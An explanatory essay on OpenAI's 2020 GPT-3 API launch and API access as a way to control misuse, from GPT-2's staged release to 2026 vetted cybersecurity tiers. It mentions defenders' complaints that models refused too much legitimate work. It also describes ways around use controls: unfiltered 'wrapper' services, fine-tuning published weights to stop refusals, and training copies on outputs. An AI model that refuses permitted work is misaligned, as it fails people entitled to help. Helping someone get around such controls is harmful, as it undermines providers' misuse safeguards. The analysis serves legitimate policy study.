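# OpenAI's 2020 API Launch and API Access as a Way to Control Misuse

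## What OpenAI announced in June 2020 and the argument it made

On 11 June 2020 OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, launched its first commercial product, a service that let outside customers use its new language model, GPT-3. OpenAI kept the model itself and gave customers access through an application programming interface (API), a connection through which a customer's software sends text to a model on the provider's servers and gets the output back. Many companies already sold software this way, but OpenAI also argued in its launch post that an API was safer than publishing the model for anyone to download, because the company could respond to misuse by changing who had access (OpenAI, 2020).

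### GPT-3 and its weights

A language model continues text. Its developer trains it on a huge body of writing, adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until it predicts the next word well. Anyone who has the finished weights can run, copy and alter the model. One way to alter it is fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model to a task or changes its behaviour. Vanian (2020), in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, reported that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion.

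GPT-3 was larger than earlier models and could often pick up a task from the text a user typed in. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, which draws on interviews with OpenAI staff and other researchers, repeats an example from the GPT-3 paper. The user writes an instruction to translate English into French, adds one finished pair ("sea otter" and "loutre de mer"), then types "cheese" and leaves the rest blank. A successful model fills in "fromage". Earlier models usually needed fine-tuning for such specific tasks, and developers who want to fine-tune a model have a reason to want its weights. With GPT-3, users could access much of what the model could do through a text box.

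An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that researchers built the API in about January 2020 so that more of their colleagues could try the model, and that the idea of selling it came soon afterwards. In June, OpenAI opened the API as a private beta, a trial limited to customers it had admitted. Everyone else could join a waiting list, and there was no charge for the first two months. Early testers included Reddit, the study site Quizlet and the legal technology company Casetext.

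### The precedent: GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI had already tried one way of limiting misuse. When it announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it withheld the full model and published a version about a twelfth of the size. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists the uses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, spam and phishing. In May OpenAI named its approach "staged release", which means publishing smaller versions of a model before larger ones while watching for harm.

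| 2019 | OpenAI publishes | Others |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million | |
| June | | A student in Munich announces a 1.5 billion copy, then holds it back |
| August | 774 million | Two students at Brown University publish a 1.5 billion copy |
| September | | Salesforce publishes CTRL, with 1.63 billion |
| November | 1.5 billion, the full model | |

The copies were cheap to make. Connor Leahy, the Munich undergraduate, wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that the project took him about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros. Google lent him the computing power for training, which he told Shevlane was worth around $43,000. His copy was much weaker than the original. He planned to publish it anyway, until a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of advanced AI, argued that doing so would undermine a habit of caution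 that might be necessary for later, more dangerous models.

Other groups went ahead and released models comparable to GPT-2, so six to seven months after OpenAI had declined to publish it, anyone could download one. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated that training their copy cost about $50,000 and stressed that two master's students with no experience in language modelling had done the work. A month later, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) released the slightly larger Salesforce model in *CTRL*.

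When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and conceded that determined actors could build such models without its help. An employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to release it. That year, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company judged too low for the detector to be used alone. A publisher that releases a model's weights therefore cannot prevent hostile fine-tuning or reliably detect the results. Another employee described the API to Shevlane as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2".

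### Three reasons for an API

In the questions and answers at the end of the launch post, OpenAI gave three reasons for choosing an API over "open-sourcing the models", which people now usually call an open-weight release.

OpenAI gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the model weights. The first was that sales would help pay for research, safety and policy work. VentureBeat cited an estimate that training GPT-3 alone cost more than $12 million. The second was that models like GPT-3 take expertise to deploy and cost a great deal to run, so only larger companies could do much with the weights, whereas an API would make the technology accessible to small ones. The third was that an API let OpenAI respond to misuse more easily. Because it could not foresee what people would do with the models, OpenAI felt it was "inherently safer" to release them through an API and widen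 access over time than to publish a model and be unable to adjust access later.

These reasons support different conclusions. The model's size explains why a small firm would want an API, but it is no reason to withhold the weights, because OpenAI could have run an API and published them as well. Revenue is a reason to withhold them, because a rival with the weights and enough hardware could sell the same service, but this would apply equally to a harmless model. Only the concern about misuse makes withholding the weights a matter of safety. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) later treated the GPT-3 service as an early case of a wider approach to deployment and described OpenAI's motives as partly commercial and partly a concern about harmful use, which fits the order and content of OpenAI's own list.

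The post separately explained why OpenAI was selling a commercial product. OpenAI said that products would bring in funding, and that working with partners would show it the challenges of using AI systems in the real world, which would guide how it deployed later systems. Learning from deployment is a reason to release a model rather than keep it in the laboratory, but it does not favour an API over a download, since people experimenting with published weights would also find problems. One could argue that an API provider learns more because it sees the requests, but OpenAI did not make that argument in the post.

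### What changed by September

OpenAI revised the questions and answers on 18 September 2020, and the post now online has the revised text. The revision changed what OpenAI said it would do about misuse but left the three reasons unchanged. The passage about "inherently safer" release was already in the post on launch day, when VentureBeat quoted it.

According to OpenAI (2020), as it still read in July, the company would end access for uses that cause people physical or mental harm, including harassment, intentional deception, radicalisation, spam and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). The company was also studying misuse with outside academics, and had so far run the beta with users it had "individually vetted".

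By September, OpenAI also described a mandatory production review of each customer's application before it could go live. It widened the grounds for cutting off a customer to include uses intended to cause harm, as well as those that did. Customers could also lose access if their applications had too few guardrails against misuse by their own users, even if they had not harmed anyone.

Reviewers put questions of this sort to each proposal:

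- Does OpenAI currently support this kind of use?
- How open-ended is the application?
- How risky is it?
- What does the developer plan to do about misuse?
- Who will the end users be?

OpenAI considered open-ended applications that let people easily generate large amounts of customisable text from any prompt especially prone to misuse. It named several possible safeguards for text generators: a human in the loop, restrictions on who may use the application, processing of the output before users see it, content filters, limits on topic and on the length of input and output, and active monitoring.

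Suppose a hypothetical tutoring company proposes a chatbot that answers school mathematics questions. Its software attaches a fixed instruction to every request, rejects anything that is not about mathematics and cuts answers off at 150 words. Pupils log in through their schools. The reviewer can quickly tell who the users are and what the application does. The main risk is a wrong answer, which matters to a pupil but is not the abuse the review was meant to catch. Some pupils will try to make the chatbot write something nasty, and may succeed, but the topic filter and word limit make it a poor tool for producing propaganda in bulk, and the login lets the company block pupils who misuse it. The proposal looks approvable if the company has a plan for handling such attempts.

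Suppose a second developer proposes a web page that passes any prompt a visitor types to GPT-3 and returns as much text as the visitor wants, with no account needed. The developer may be honest and still have no answer to the question about end users. The page would also undermine OpenAI's review of other developers, because a spammer whom OpenAI had turned away could use the page instead. Shevlane describes this kind of "wrapper", which gives users the full model and so gets around the other controls, as the extreme case of what OpenAI would not approve. The developer could add logins, length limits and a filter, but that would make it a different product.

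Real proposals fell between these two. One of the launch testers, the game company Latitude, made AI Dungeon, a text adventure that is open-ended by design: the player steers the story and the model writes what happens next. Open-endedness was a difficulty for the whole service, since OpenAI advertised it as suitable for virtually any English language task but treated that generality as a warning sign when a customer wanted to offer it to others.

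One employee told Shevlane that OpenAI staff reviewing an application might ask for changes, such as adding a login, or request test accounts to try it themselves. Packt's *Going live*, a later handbook for developers, says that an application counted as live once more than five people, including colleagues, received its output, and that OpenAI could revoke a developer's access without warning for going live without approval.

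### The misuse argument and its unstated conditions

Set out as premises, the argument about misuse runs like this:

1. Nobody can predict all the uses that people will find for a general language model.
2. A developer cannot recall weights once it has published them.
3. A developer can limit API access, and can end it.
4. So it is safer to start with few users and permitted uses, and to widen access as experience accumulates.

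Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, summarized the second premise in an interview for Tech Brew's *On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman*: "There's no undo button for open source." The argument is appealing because it requires only that GPT-3 might turn out to be dangerous and that one of the two options leaves room to change course. A company that starts with an API can still publish the weights later, but it cannot take them back once they are published. Staged release also began small and widened, but each stage put another set of weights permanently into circulation.

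API access is only partly reversible, because ending a customer's access stops further output but does not remove what the customer has already generated. Under OpenAI's premises, there is also no point at which publishing the model would become acceptable, since a harmful use might always emerge later. Concluding that harm will be lower because access can be ended also requires four assumptions that OpenAI did not state as conditions.

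The provider has to recognise misuse when it happens. An API operator has an advantage over someone searching the internet for machine-written text because it knows what its own model wrote, but it may not know where the text went. A paragraph praising a politician reads the same whether a campaign volunteer wanted help with a speech or someone wanted posts for two hundred fake accounts.

Cutting that customer off also achieves little if an equivalent model is free to download. In the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI had acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce its results, and had claimed only that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give the field time for discussion. OpenAI did not acknowledge this in the 2020 post, though it had more reason to think GPT-3 would be hard to copy. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $12 million, about 240 times what the Brown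 students had reported spending on their copy of GPT-2. A model has a "compute moat" when few others can afford to train one like it, and this protection from copying lasts only while training remains that expensive.

Controlling misuse through an API also depends on the provider's willingness to act against paying customers. OpenAI's first reason for the API was revenue, and its last was the ability to turn customers away. These aims hardly conflict in a free trial with a waiting list, because refusing someone loses almost no revenue. They conflict more once the company depends on the income, and most when a large customer's use is doubtful but not plainly abusive.

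Finally, the provider has to share what it learns. The argument can work privately without this condition, since OpenAI could adjust its own rules without telling anyone. But outsiders need the information to judge whether access is widening for good reasons, and other developers need it to avoid the same mistakes. The main text of the post contains a general promise to share lessons, which remained after the revision. In July, the answer about bias still included a pledge by OpenAI to share what it learned and a hope that other developers would do the same, but both sentences were gone by September. Academics could apply to study the models through the API, but tens of thousands of applications had come in, and OpenAI was starting with "a very limited number of researchers" and giving priority to work on fairness and representation.

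## The case for serving models through an API, and how it spread

OpenAI made its case for the API in a few sentences of a launch post. Shevlane developed that case into a general theory he called structured access, in which a developer lets people use and study an AI system under controls, without giving them the means to copy or alter it. He compared this to laboratories that provide a useful service by printing DNA to order, but have to screen the orders in case someone is trying to make a bioweapon.

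### Controls on use and controls on copying

Use controls govern who may use a system, for what purpose and how. A developer can build them into the software, for example by training a model to refuse certain requests, or into the procedures around it, such as vetting customers and limiting how many requests each can send. In Shevlane's example, a developer who does not want a language model to diagnose illness could strip medical text from the training data, or leave the model unchanged and turn away customers who want to offer diagnosis.

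Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls by altering the system or building their own version. The most obvious one is keeping the weights private, so that nobody outside can fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests or teach it a skill the developer deliberately left out.

Keeping a model's weights private does not prevent all copying, because a customer can collect the model's outputs and train another model on them. The GPT-3 API had usage quotas, and by default it showed only the five most likely candidates for each next piece of text. Shevlane presumes that OpenAI set this limit because the full list of probabilities would be more useful for training a copy. An OpenAI employee thought that only the largest customers could collect enough outputs to matter.

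In principle, a developer could build both kinds of control into a model that runs on the customer's computer. Researchers have tried encrypting the weights so that the model works only with a secret key, and adding weights that ruin its performance if anyone changes them. Shevlane treats a model on the developer's servers as the standard case and considers control on the customer's computer "an uphill struggle", because the developer cannot watch what happens there.

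### Why a developer cannot publish only the safe part

The theory rests on a distinction between information and tools. A trained model is a file that people can inspect, copy and share, and on suitable hardware it is also a tool. Publishing the weights gives people both the information and the tool, whereas an API only lets them use the tool, and the provider can limit or revoke that access.

A developer can't release the useful part of a language model and withhold the harmful part, because the same weights can produce a sales letter or a phishing email. Developers can often separate factual information in this way. A sniffer dog, for example, can alert police to explosives in a bag without revealing what else is in it.

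Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with a chatbot called DialoGPT. Worried about offensive output, they published the model without the code needed to generate text. Users couldn't use the model unless they found replacement code online, which gave them full use of it. Shevlane concludes that there is "no sweet spot" at which a user knows enough to do only good things with a model. GPT-2's staged release had a similar weakness because the smaller versions were worse at most tasks, including harmless ones. Shevlane therefore classes the staged release as selective disclosure of information rather than structured access.

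### Judging applications and changing course

An API lets an AI company judge each application separately, which Shevlane calls risk disaggregation. Publishing a model's weights, by contrast, is a single decision that covers every future use. With GPT-3, OpenAI could approve a mathematics tutor and refuse a spam generator, although both would run on the same model. It could also check whether the tutor was still being used as approved. For example, the tutor's developer might place each pupil's question in a template containing sample answers, including one that declines to name a presidential candidate because the chatbot only discusses mathematics. OpenAI could see whether later requests still contained the template.

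OpenAI also began to consider more kinds of risk. Its discussion of GPT-2 had centred on fake text produced in large volumes. The GPT-3 guidelines also covered medical diagnosis, extracting personal information, classifying people by protected characteristics and writing articles designed to rank well in search engines. Shevlane argues that people pay most attention to the risks they can do something about, but acknowledges that GPT-3 was more capable and that OpenAI had had more time to consider the risks.

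An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that it was very difficult to write these finer distinctions into legal terms. The employee said OpenAI would not mind a researcher showing GPT-3's output to friends and colleagues, but would mind if the same researcher gave a public talk with GPT-3 on the screen and asked it about Muhammad.

Unlike staged release, an API also lets the developer reverse a decision. This helps with the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that people usually learn what a technology does to society only after it has spread too far to undo. The provider of an API can see early on how people are using the model, then narrow or withdraw access. OpenAI could therefore offer its largest model immediately and refine the rules later. In April 2021, its monitoring detected players of AI Dungeon generating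 sexual stories about children, and OpenAI asked the game's makers to add a filter. An employee admitted being "somewhat surprised" by the problem, which supports OpenAI's premise that nobody can predict every use.

This is only a partial answer to the dilemma, because the provider may not see effects beyond its own customers and because decisions become harder to reverse over time. Once customers have built businesses on a permitted use, banning it disrupts them and costs the provider money. Shevlane expected that the two sides would usually agree on a change to the product.

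### A bottleneck and a filter

Shevlane describes the strategy behind GPT-3 as having two parts. The first is a bottleneck, in which people who can't download an equivalent model have to go through OpenAI or another company that restricts use. The computation needed to train GPT-3, more than 100 times as much as for GPT-2, created this bottleneck. The second part is a filter that lets acceptable uses through and blocks the rest, which the API made possible.

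GPT-3 also suited API access because few people could have run it themselves. Connor Leahy, who had held back his copy of GPT-2 but was now trying to build an open version of GPT-3, estimated that running it would take hardware worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The filtering had to be largely automatic because by March 2021 GPT-3 was generating an average of 4.5 billion words a day, far more than people could read. OpenAI built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, including one for political content that could help it spot election propaganda. It also gave developers safety tools, such as a classifier for toxic text. One employee said the company could extend its control by assuming developers were "well-intentioned but lazy" and would use whatever tools made their work easier.

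API access could control misuse even if several companies had comparable models, but only if all of them restricted use. One open-weight release, or one company selling unmonitored access, could undermine the others' restrictions. OpenAI's staff knew that this control over access was temporary, and one of them expected the company's advantage to last "a year, at best".

Shevlane acknowledges that OpenAI may not have planned this. Many of its decision-makers may never have thought in these terms, or they may have wanted a good business strategy and got protection against misuse as a bonus. One interviewee seemed to share his interpretation, but he did not know how common that view was inside the company. His account is therefore better evidence of what an API can do than of why OpenAI chose one.

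The API also did not let OpenAI control the ideas behind GPT-3. OpenAI's researchers had published a paper showing how much a model could gain from scale, and other laboratories could use that finding without the weights. Leahy told Shevlane that "99.9% of the damage" was done when the paper came out. Shevlane did not endorse that figure, but he compared the criticism of the API to a drunk looking for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see.

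Shevlane also thought structured access needed development. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, he proposed that outside researchers could send in code to analyse a model's inner workings and receive the results, without holding the weights. Because structured access gives the developer a lot of power, he suggested that a neutral third party could decide which applications to permit.

### How other developers took it up

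Cohere in Canada and AI21 Labs in Israel trained models similar to GPT-3, sold access through APIs and adopted usage rules much like OpenAI's. Shevlane noticed that AI21's terms linked the company's own name to OpenAI's charter in several places. An OpenAI employee told him that OpenAI had published its documentation partly to influence how others governed language models.

On 2 June 2022 the three companies issued joint recommendations, in OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022). They advised developers to:

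- publish rules against harmful uses such as spam, fraud and astroturfing
- enforce the rules, for example with rate limits, content filters, monitoring and approval of applications before launch
- evaluate models and document their weaknesses
- seek views from people with varied backgrounds
- disclose what they learn about safety and misuse
- treat everyone who works on the models with respect, including the people hired to label data.

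Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sent statements supporting the recommendations. So did Percy Liang, director of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, though he wanted more voices from academia, industry and civil society in the next round. The companies making the recommendations hoped they would also help developers who published their models' weights. Many of them would, but a developer cannot put a rate limit on a model that people run on their own computers. The recommendations were also voluntary, so they could not guarantee that developers would all show the restraint on which the bottleneck depended.

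OpenAI restated its argument in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), published in April, shortly after the release of GPT-4. It repeats the 2020 launch post's points about unforeseeable uses and responding to misuse, and adds that offering models through an API helps the company build safeguards against "the real ways people misuse our systems". The launch post had presented learning from deployment as a reason to sell a product, but OpenAI now tied it directly to keeping the model on its own servers.

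By then, "open or closed" was too crude a description of the choices available. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access:

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No direct access to the model or its components | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A simple interface to a model on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
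| Cloud-based or API | Access for software, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The model, but not every component, such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The model and all its components | BLOOM |

Outsiders can audit and study a system more easily towards the open end of the scale, but the developer finds it harder to control the risks. Staged release doesn't fit neatly on the scale because it is a schedule that can move a system through several of the other levels. For example, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

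Solaiman also separates the level of access from whether a developer screens users or lets in the public. Two companies that both offer an API can exercise very different amounts of control. One company's control can also change over time, as OpenAI's did.

### From vetting to open sign-up

On 18 November 2021, OpenAI ended the API's waiting list for developers in supported countries. OpenAI (2021) said that progress on safeguards made this possible, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions better. It still reviewed developers' applications before they went live, and it prohibited adult content because its system could not reliably tell harmful from acceptable material.

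OpenAI told developers who applied for production review, which it later called pre-launch review, to expect an approval, a request for more information or a refusal, typically within two business days. It then ended the process in two steps, according to the changelog of its *Usage policies* (2026). From 25 October 2022 developers no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application, and from 9 November they no longer had to register their applications at all. Three weeks later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot of the kind it had discouraged its customers from building.

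The end of review got wider attention on 1 March 2023, when chief executive Sam Altman mentioned it in a tweet that Gizmodo (2023) reproduced. OpenAI explained the change in several ways:

- In November 2022 it expected automated and manual monitoring to be "more effective at preventing misuse" and to cause developers less friction, in words that a user copied into the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*.
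- In March 2023 it wrote that better automated monitoring had "unlocked" the change, in OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*.
- It also pointed out that it had approved "the overwhelming majority of apps", as Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps* reported.

A high approval rate is weak evidence that the review was unnecessary, because developers could read the rules beforehand and drop a doubtful idea, and reviewers sometimes asked for changes before approving a product. Review and monitoring also catch different problems. A reviewer can ask who will use a product before it launches, while a classifier usually works only from the text.

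### The return of vetting for cybersecurity

In February 2026, OpenAI brought back vetting for a much narrower purpose. It began a pilot that offered stronger cybersecurity capabilities to people whose identity and trustworthiness it had checked. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that it is hard to judge intentions from a request. A request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" might come from the software's owner, who wants to repair it, or from a thief. Refusing both would fail the owner, so OpenAI bases access on who is asking.

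The programme grew into Daybreak, which gained two tiers of access on 10 August. Days earlier, OpenAI had delayed its Astra model because the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Cyber defenders had been complaining that AI models refused too much of their legitimate work.

By late November, OpenAI offered the following access:

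| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Ordinary customers | Approved adults, companies and governments | Approved businesses |
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

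OpenAI may require applicants to describe their security work and provide information that helps verify their identity. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Approved applicants may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell their access or build it into a product for customers. An administrator has to switch Daybreak on for particular users or projects.

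The tiers differ greatly in what they allow. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as getting past a login system or developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removed the filters around Sol, but Sol's training, also a use control in Shevlane's terms, still made it refuse most of these requests.

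OpenAI monitors Daybreak customers and requires legal attestations. In February it said that the monitoring used automated classifiers to look for signs of suspicious cyber activity, and in August it was still working on improvements. From 1 September individual customers also had to protect their accounts with hardware security keys, which make it harder for others to take over a trusted account.

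Under revised usage policies that took effect on 20 November 2026, OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' outputs to train substitutes, on the grounds that the new models could gain the capabilities without the safeguards. This reproduction control also protects OpenAI from competitors, since it covers harmless models as well as dangerous ones. The company now also requires prior approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models, but not for developers who use a model to power features of their own applications. OpenAI has thus restored advance review for the "wrapper" that worried it in 2020, while it relies on monitoring for most other applications.

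## The case against: closed research, concentrated power and commercial motive

Keeping GPT-3's weights private kept them from researchers as well as spammers. In July 2020, a month after the launch, Connor Leahy and two others set up a chat server for people who wanted to build an open copy of the model. The group, EleutherAI, is now a non-profit research institute. Most of its early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) explain in *EleutherAI* that the group wanted the public to be able to study such a model, so that its dangers would not stay "behind closed doors".

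### Research that needs the weights

In *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, EleutherAI argued that openly releasing a model like GPT-3 would make AI safer. The first dangerous AI system might be a scaled-up version of such models, with no new scientific idea behind it. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so models of its size were safe enough to study, and researchers could learn how they work before more powerful ones arrived. Researchers needed an open large model to do this because interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, requires the model itself, and some abilities appear only in large models.

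EleutherAI said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, because nobody could know what it might do. In saying so, the group accepted much of OpenAI's argument about unforeseeable uses, which left the two sides disagreeing about how large a model was too large to release. EleutherAI was also reassured by GPT-3's record, but people could use GPT-3 only on OpenAI's terms. That record suggested that the model would not get out of control by itself, but gave little evidence of what people might do with a copy they could alter.

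When Shevlane asked Leahy to compare misuse with the problem of controlling advanced AI at all, Leahy called misuse "basically trivial", because a system that nobody can control is dangerous whoever owns it.

Academic researchers made related complaints. BigScience, a collaboration organised by the company Hugging Face, objected that many universities could not access models like GPT-3, and that those with access still lacked the material to answer important questions. A Stanford report on "foundation models" (large models that people adapt to many tasks) criticised OpenAI for offering GPT-3 only through an API and to a limited pool of people.

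API users could not:

- inspect the weights, or the activations, which are the signals inside the model as it processes a text
- edit the weights, for example to test what a particular group of neurons does
- search the training data to check whether an impressive answer was new or copied from the internet
- compare checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training
- run unlimited experiments, because OpenAI set quotas.

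Leahy told Shevlane about an experiment that EleutherAI had run on its own models and that API users could not have run on GPT-3. The group trained small classifiers to detect qualities such as rudeness from the activations at each layer. The classifiers improved with depth until the last layer, where their performance collapsed.

Outsiders could still learn a lot from the text that GPT-3 produced. TruthfulQA (Lin and colleagues) measured how truthfully it answered questions, and Abid and colleagues found that it had a persistent bias against Muslims. Perez and colleagues disputed OpenAI's claim that the model could learn a task from a few examples, arguing that its scores depended on users having already tried different prompts. Customers also got better code from GPT-3 than OpenAI's own staff had. An OpenAI employee said that interpretability researchers did not need the largest models,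 because they still understood so little about small ones.

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, examined how researchers had obtained the models they studied in 66 AI safety papers:

| Research area | Papers | API | Open-source | Built in-house | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 25 | 0 | 9 | 14 | 2 |
| Alignment (making models behave as people intend) | 19 | 0 | 8 | 11 | 0 |
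| Evaluation | 15 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Robustness | 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The search began with papers from five AI companies, so it probably overstates how much work is done in-house. Its results still fit the complaint, because researchers who relied on an API alone mostly evaluated model behaviour, and none of them published on alignment or interpretability.

Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all mainly academics, said that access influenced which projects they took on. One wanted to study how models keep track of which letter stands for which word. GPT-4 did this easily, but the large open models struggled, so there was little reason to look for the mechanism inside them. This counts against the OpenAI employee's suggestion that small models would be enough.

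As a remedy, Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API" for trusted researchers. It would show the probabilities behind each output, keep old versions available, allow flexible fine-tuning, offer related models for comparison and disclose more about how the developer trained them. Even this proposal did not include access to weights and activations, which Bucknall and Trager thought could become essential if interpretability matured.

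By 2026 developers had built only part of this. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers who check models for dangerous capabilities can usually send prompts and read the answers, but can't examine the model's internals. They typically get days rather than weeks for testing. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also describes access to model internals as "highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion.

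Deeper access is risky for the developer because the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal its size and design. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage this risk with contracts, audit trails and software that analyses a model without handing over its weights, though some of the privacy software is still too slow or cumbersome for large models. They propose three levels of access, from prompts alone to full inspection and fine-tuning.

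In one respect, the original GPT-3 service was better for researchers than today's commercial chatbots. It gave them a bare language model, whereas the chatbots surround the model with hidden instructions, filters and search tools. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that an outsider can't tell which part produced a given answer, and that nobody can repeat the early experiments on GPT-3 because OpenAI has retired the original models. Research into a model's internals still depends largely on published weights or a job at the company that trained it. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) listed academic research on model internals among the benefits of releasing weights.

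### Who decides what a model is for

OpenAI decided who could use GPT-3 and which businesses could build on it. During the beta, Shevlane saw a researcher complain on Twitter about not having access, then thank the company's chief technology officer the next day for providing it. In March 2022 OpenAI offered the service in 152 countries, but not in China or Russia.

EleutherAI rejects this arrangement on principle. It holds that decisions about such technologies should not rest with "the employees of a handful of companies" that develop them for profit. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a US Senate forum, its executive director, Biderman, argued that a developer cannot know in advance what will be acceptable in every setting, and that the people deploying a model should have enough information to judge for themselves. She also said that companies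 regularly suspend researchers' accounts for testing the limits of their models. She gave no figures, but a provider can cut off a critic who depends on its API, which it could not do if the critic had downloaded the weights.

Shevlane accepts that an API gives its provider power, but replies that it also gives governments "something to grasp onto". A government that wants to keep a language model out of disinformation campaigns can order the provider to refuse customers who run them, and then check that the provider has complied. Once the weights are public, the government has to find the users one by one.

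He illustrates this with an early draft of the European Union's AI Act. Suppose a university group trains a model and publishes it, and a company then fine-tunes it and sells a product. The draft placed duties, including some about training data, on the "provider" that brings a system to market. Those duties would fall on the company, even though the university group, which brought nothing to market, had chosen most of the data. If the group instead offered the model through an API for commercial use, one organisation would be legally responsible both for choosing the data and for bringing the system to market.

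Shevlane also distinguishes two meanings of "democratisation". People in the AI industry often mean wide use, where more people can run the technology. He is more interested in collective control, where a population can decide together which uses to allow. Publishing a model's weights promotes wide use but weakens collective control, because even a majority cannot recall the copies. Wide use also doesn't necessarily help people with little power, since the new users include police forces and others who already have power.

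This answers the objection only where a government regulates the provider. In 2020 OpenAI wrote its own usage rules and rewrote them three months later. One employee told Shevlane that small companies should not be making these decisions but had to "in the absence of any decent regulatory regime or norms". Until such a regime exists, the public has about as much say over an API as over any other company's product. The API does keep regulation possible, which is an advantage over published weights, but that advantage is lost if someone else publishes an equivalent model before legislators act.

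Even regulation may leave much of the choice to the company. Under the EU's code of practice, developers who sign up should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models. The code doesn't specify what that means in practice, which is why Charnock and colleagues wrote their proposal. Shevlane also limits his claim to democratic countries. A government could order a provider to block dissidents as well as spammers, and users abroad can't vote for the regulator they depend on.

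*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the choice as dependent on the model, because publishing the weights of some models could enable serious misuse, while keeping others private could concentrate a great deal of power.

### The Microsoft licence and the profit motive

OpenAI's launch post listed revenue first among its reasons for releasing the API, and critics suspected that it was the main one. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI wrote that building a product was the obvious way to cover its costs, "but that would mean changing our focus", a line that TechTalks later quoted in criticism. OpenAI planned instead to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. By the autumn of 2020, it was both building a product and licensing its technology.

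On 22 September 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products and services, and that API customers would see no change. Microsoft (2020) called the licence exclusive. When Gizmodo asked what the licence covered, a spokesperson said that Microsoft had "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model".

Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, tweeted that the deal seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured the company, as CNN (2020) reported. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told GeekWire that OpenAI should rename itself "ClosedAI". Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, defended the deal. He thought OpenAI was still working to benefit humanity and had to become more commercial to compete with corporate laboratories.

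The licence is consistent with the argument about misuse, because OpenAI could hold Microsoft to a contract in a way it could never hold the public. But OpenAI's announcement did not say what rules on misuse Microsoft would follow. The deal also gave a large investor access to technology that OpenAI was withholding from universities, which is hard to explain by the risk of misuse alone.

A policy can be both profitable and safe. Selling access and preventing misuse both require control over who uses the model, and Shevlane describes the API as a product of OpenAI's commercial incentives that also gave the company unusual power to govern a research model. A profit motive is therefore weak evidence against the policy. Cases where profit and safety would require different policies are more informative.

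How a company handles research access is one sign of whether it is worried about misuse or protecting its technology. A vetted academic who inspects activations is unlikely to start a spam campaign, but their findings could help a competitor. A company worried only about misuse would therefore be fairly generous with such access. The limited access of 2026 looks more like that of a company protecting its technology, although preventing theft of the weights is also a safety reason to limit access.

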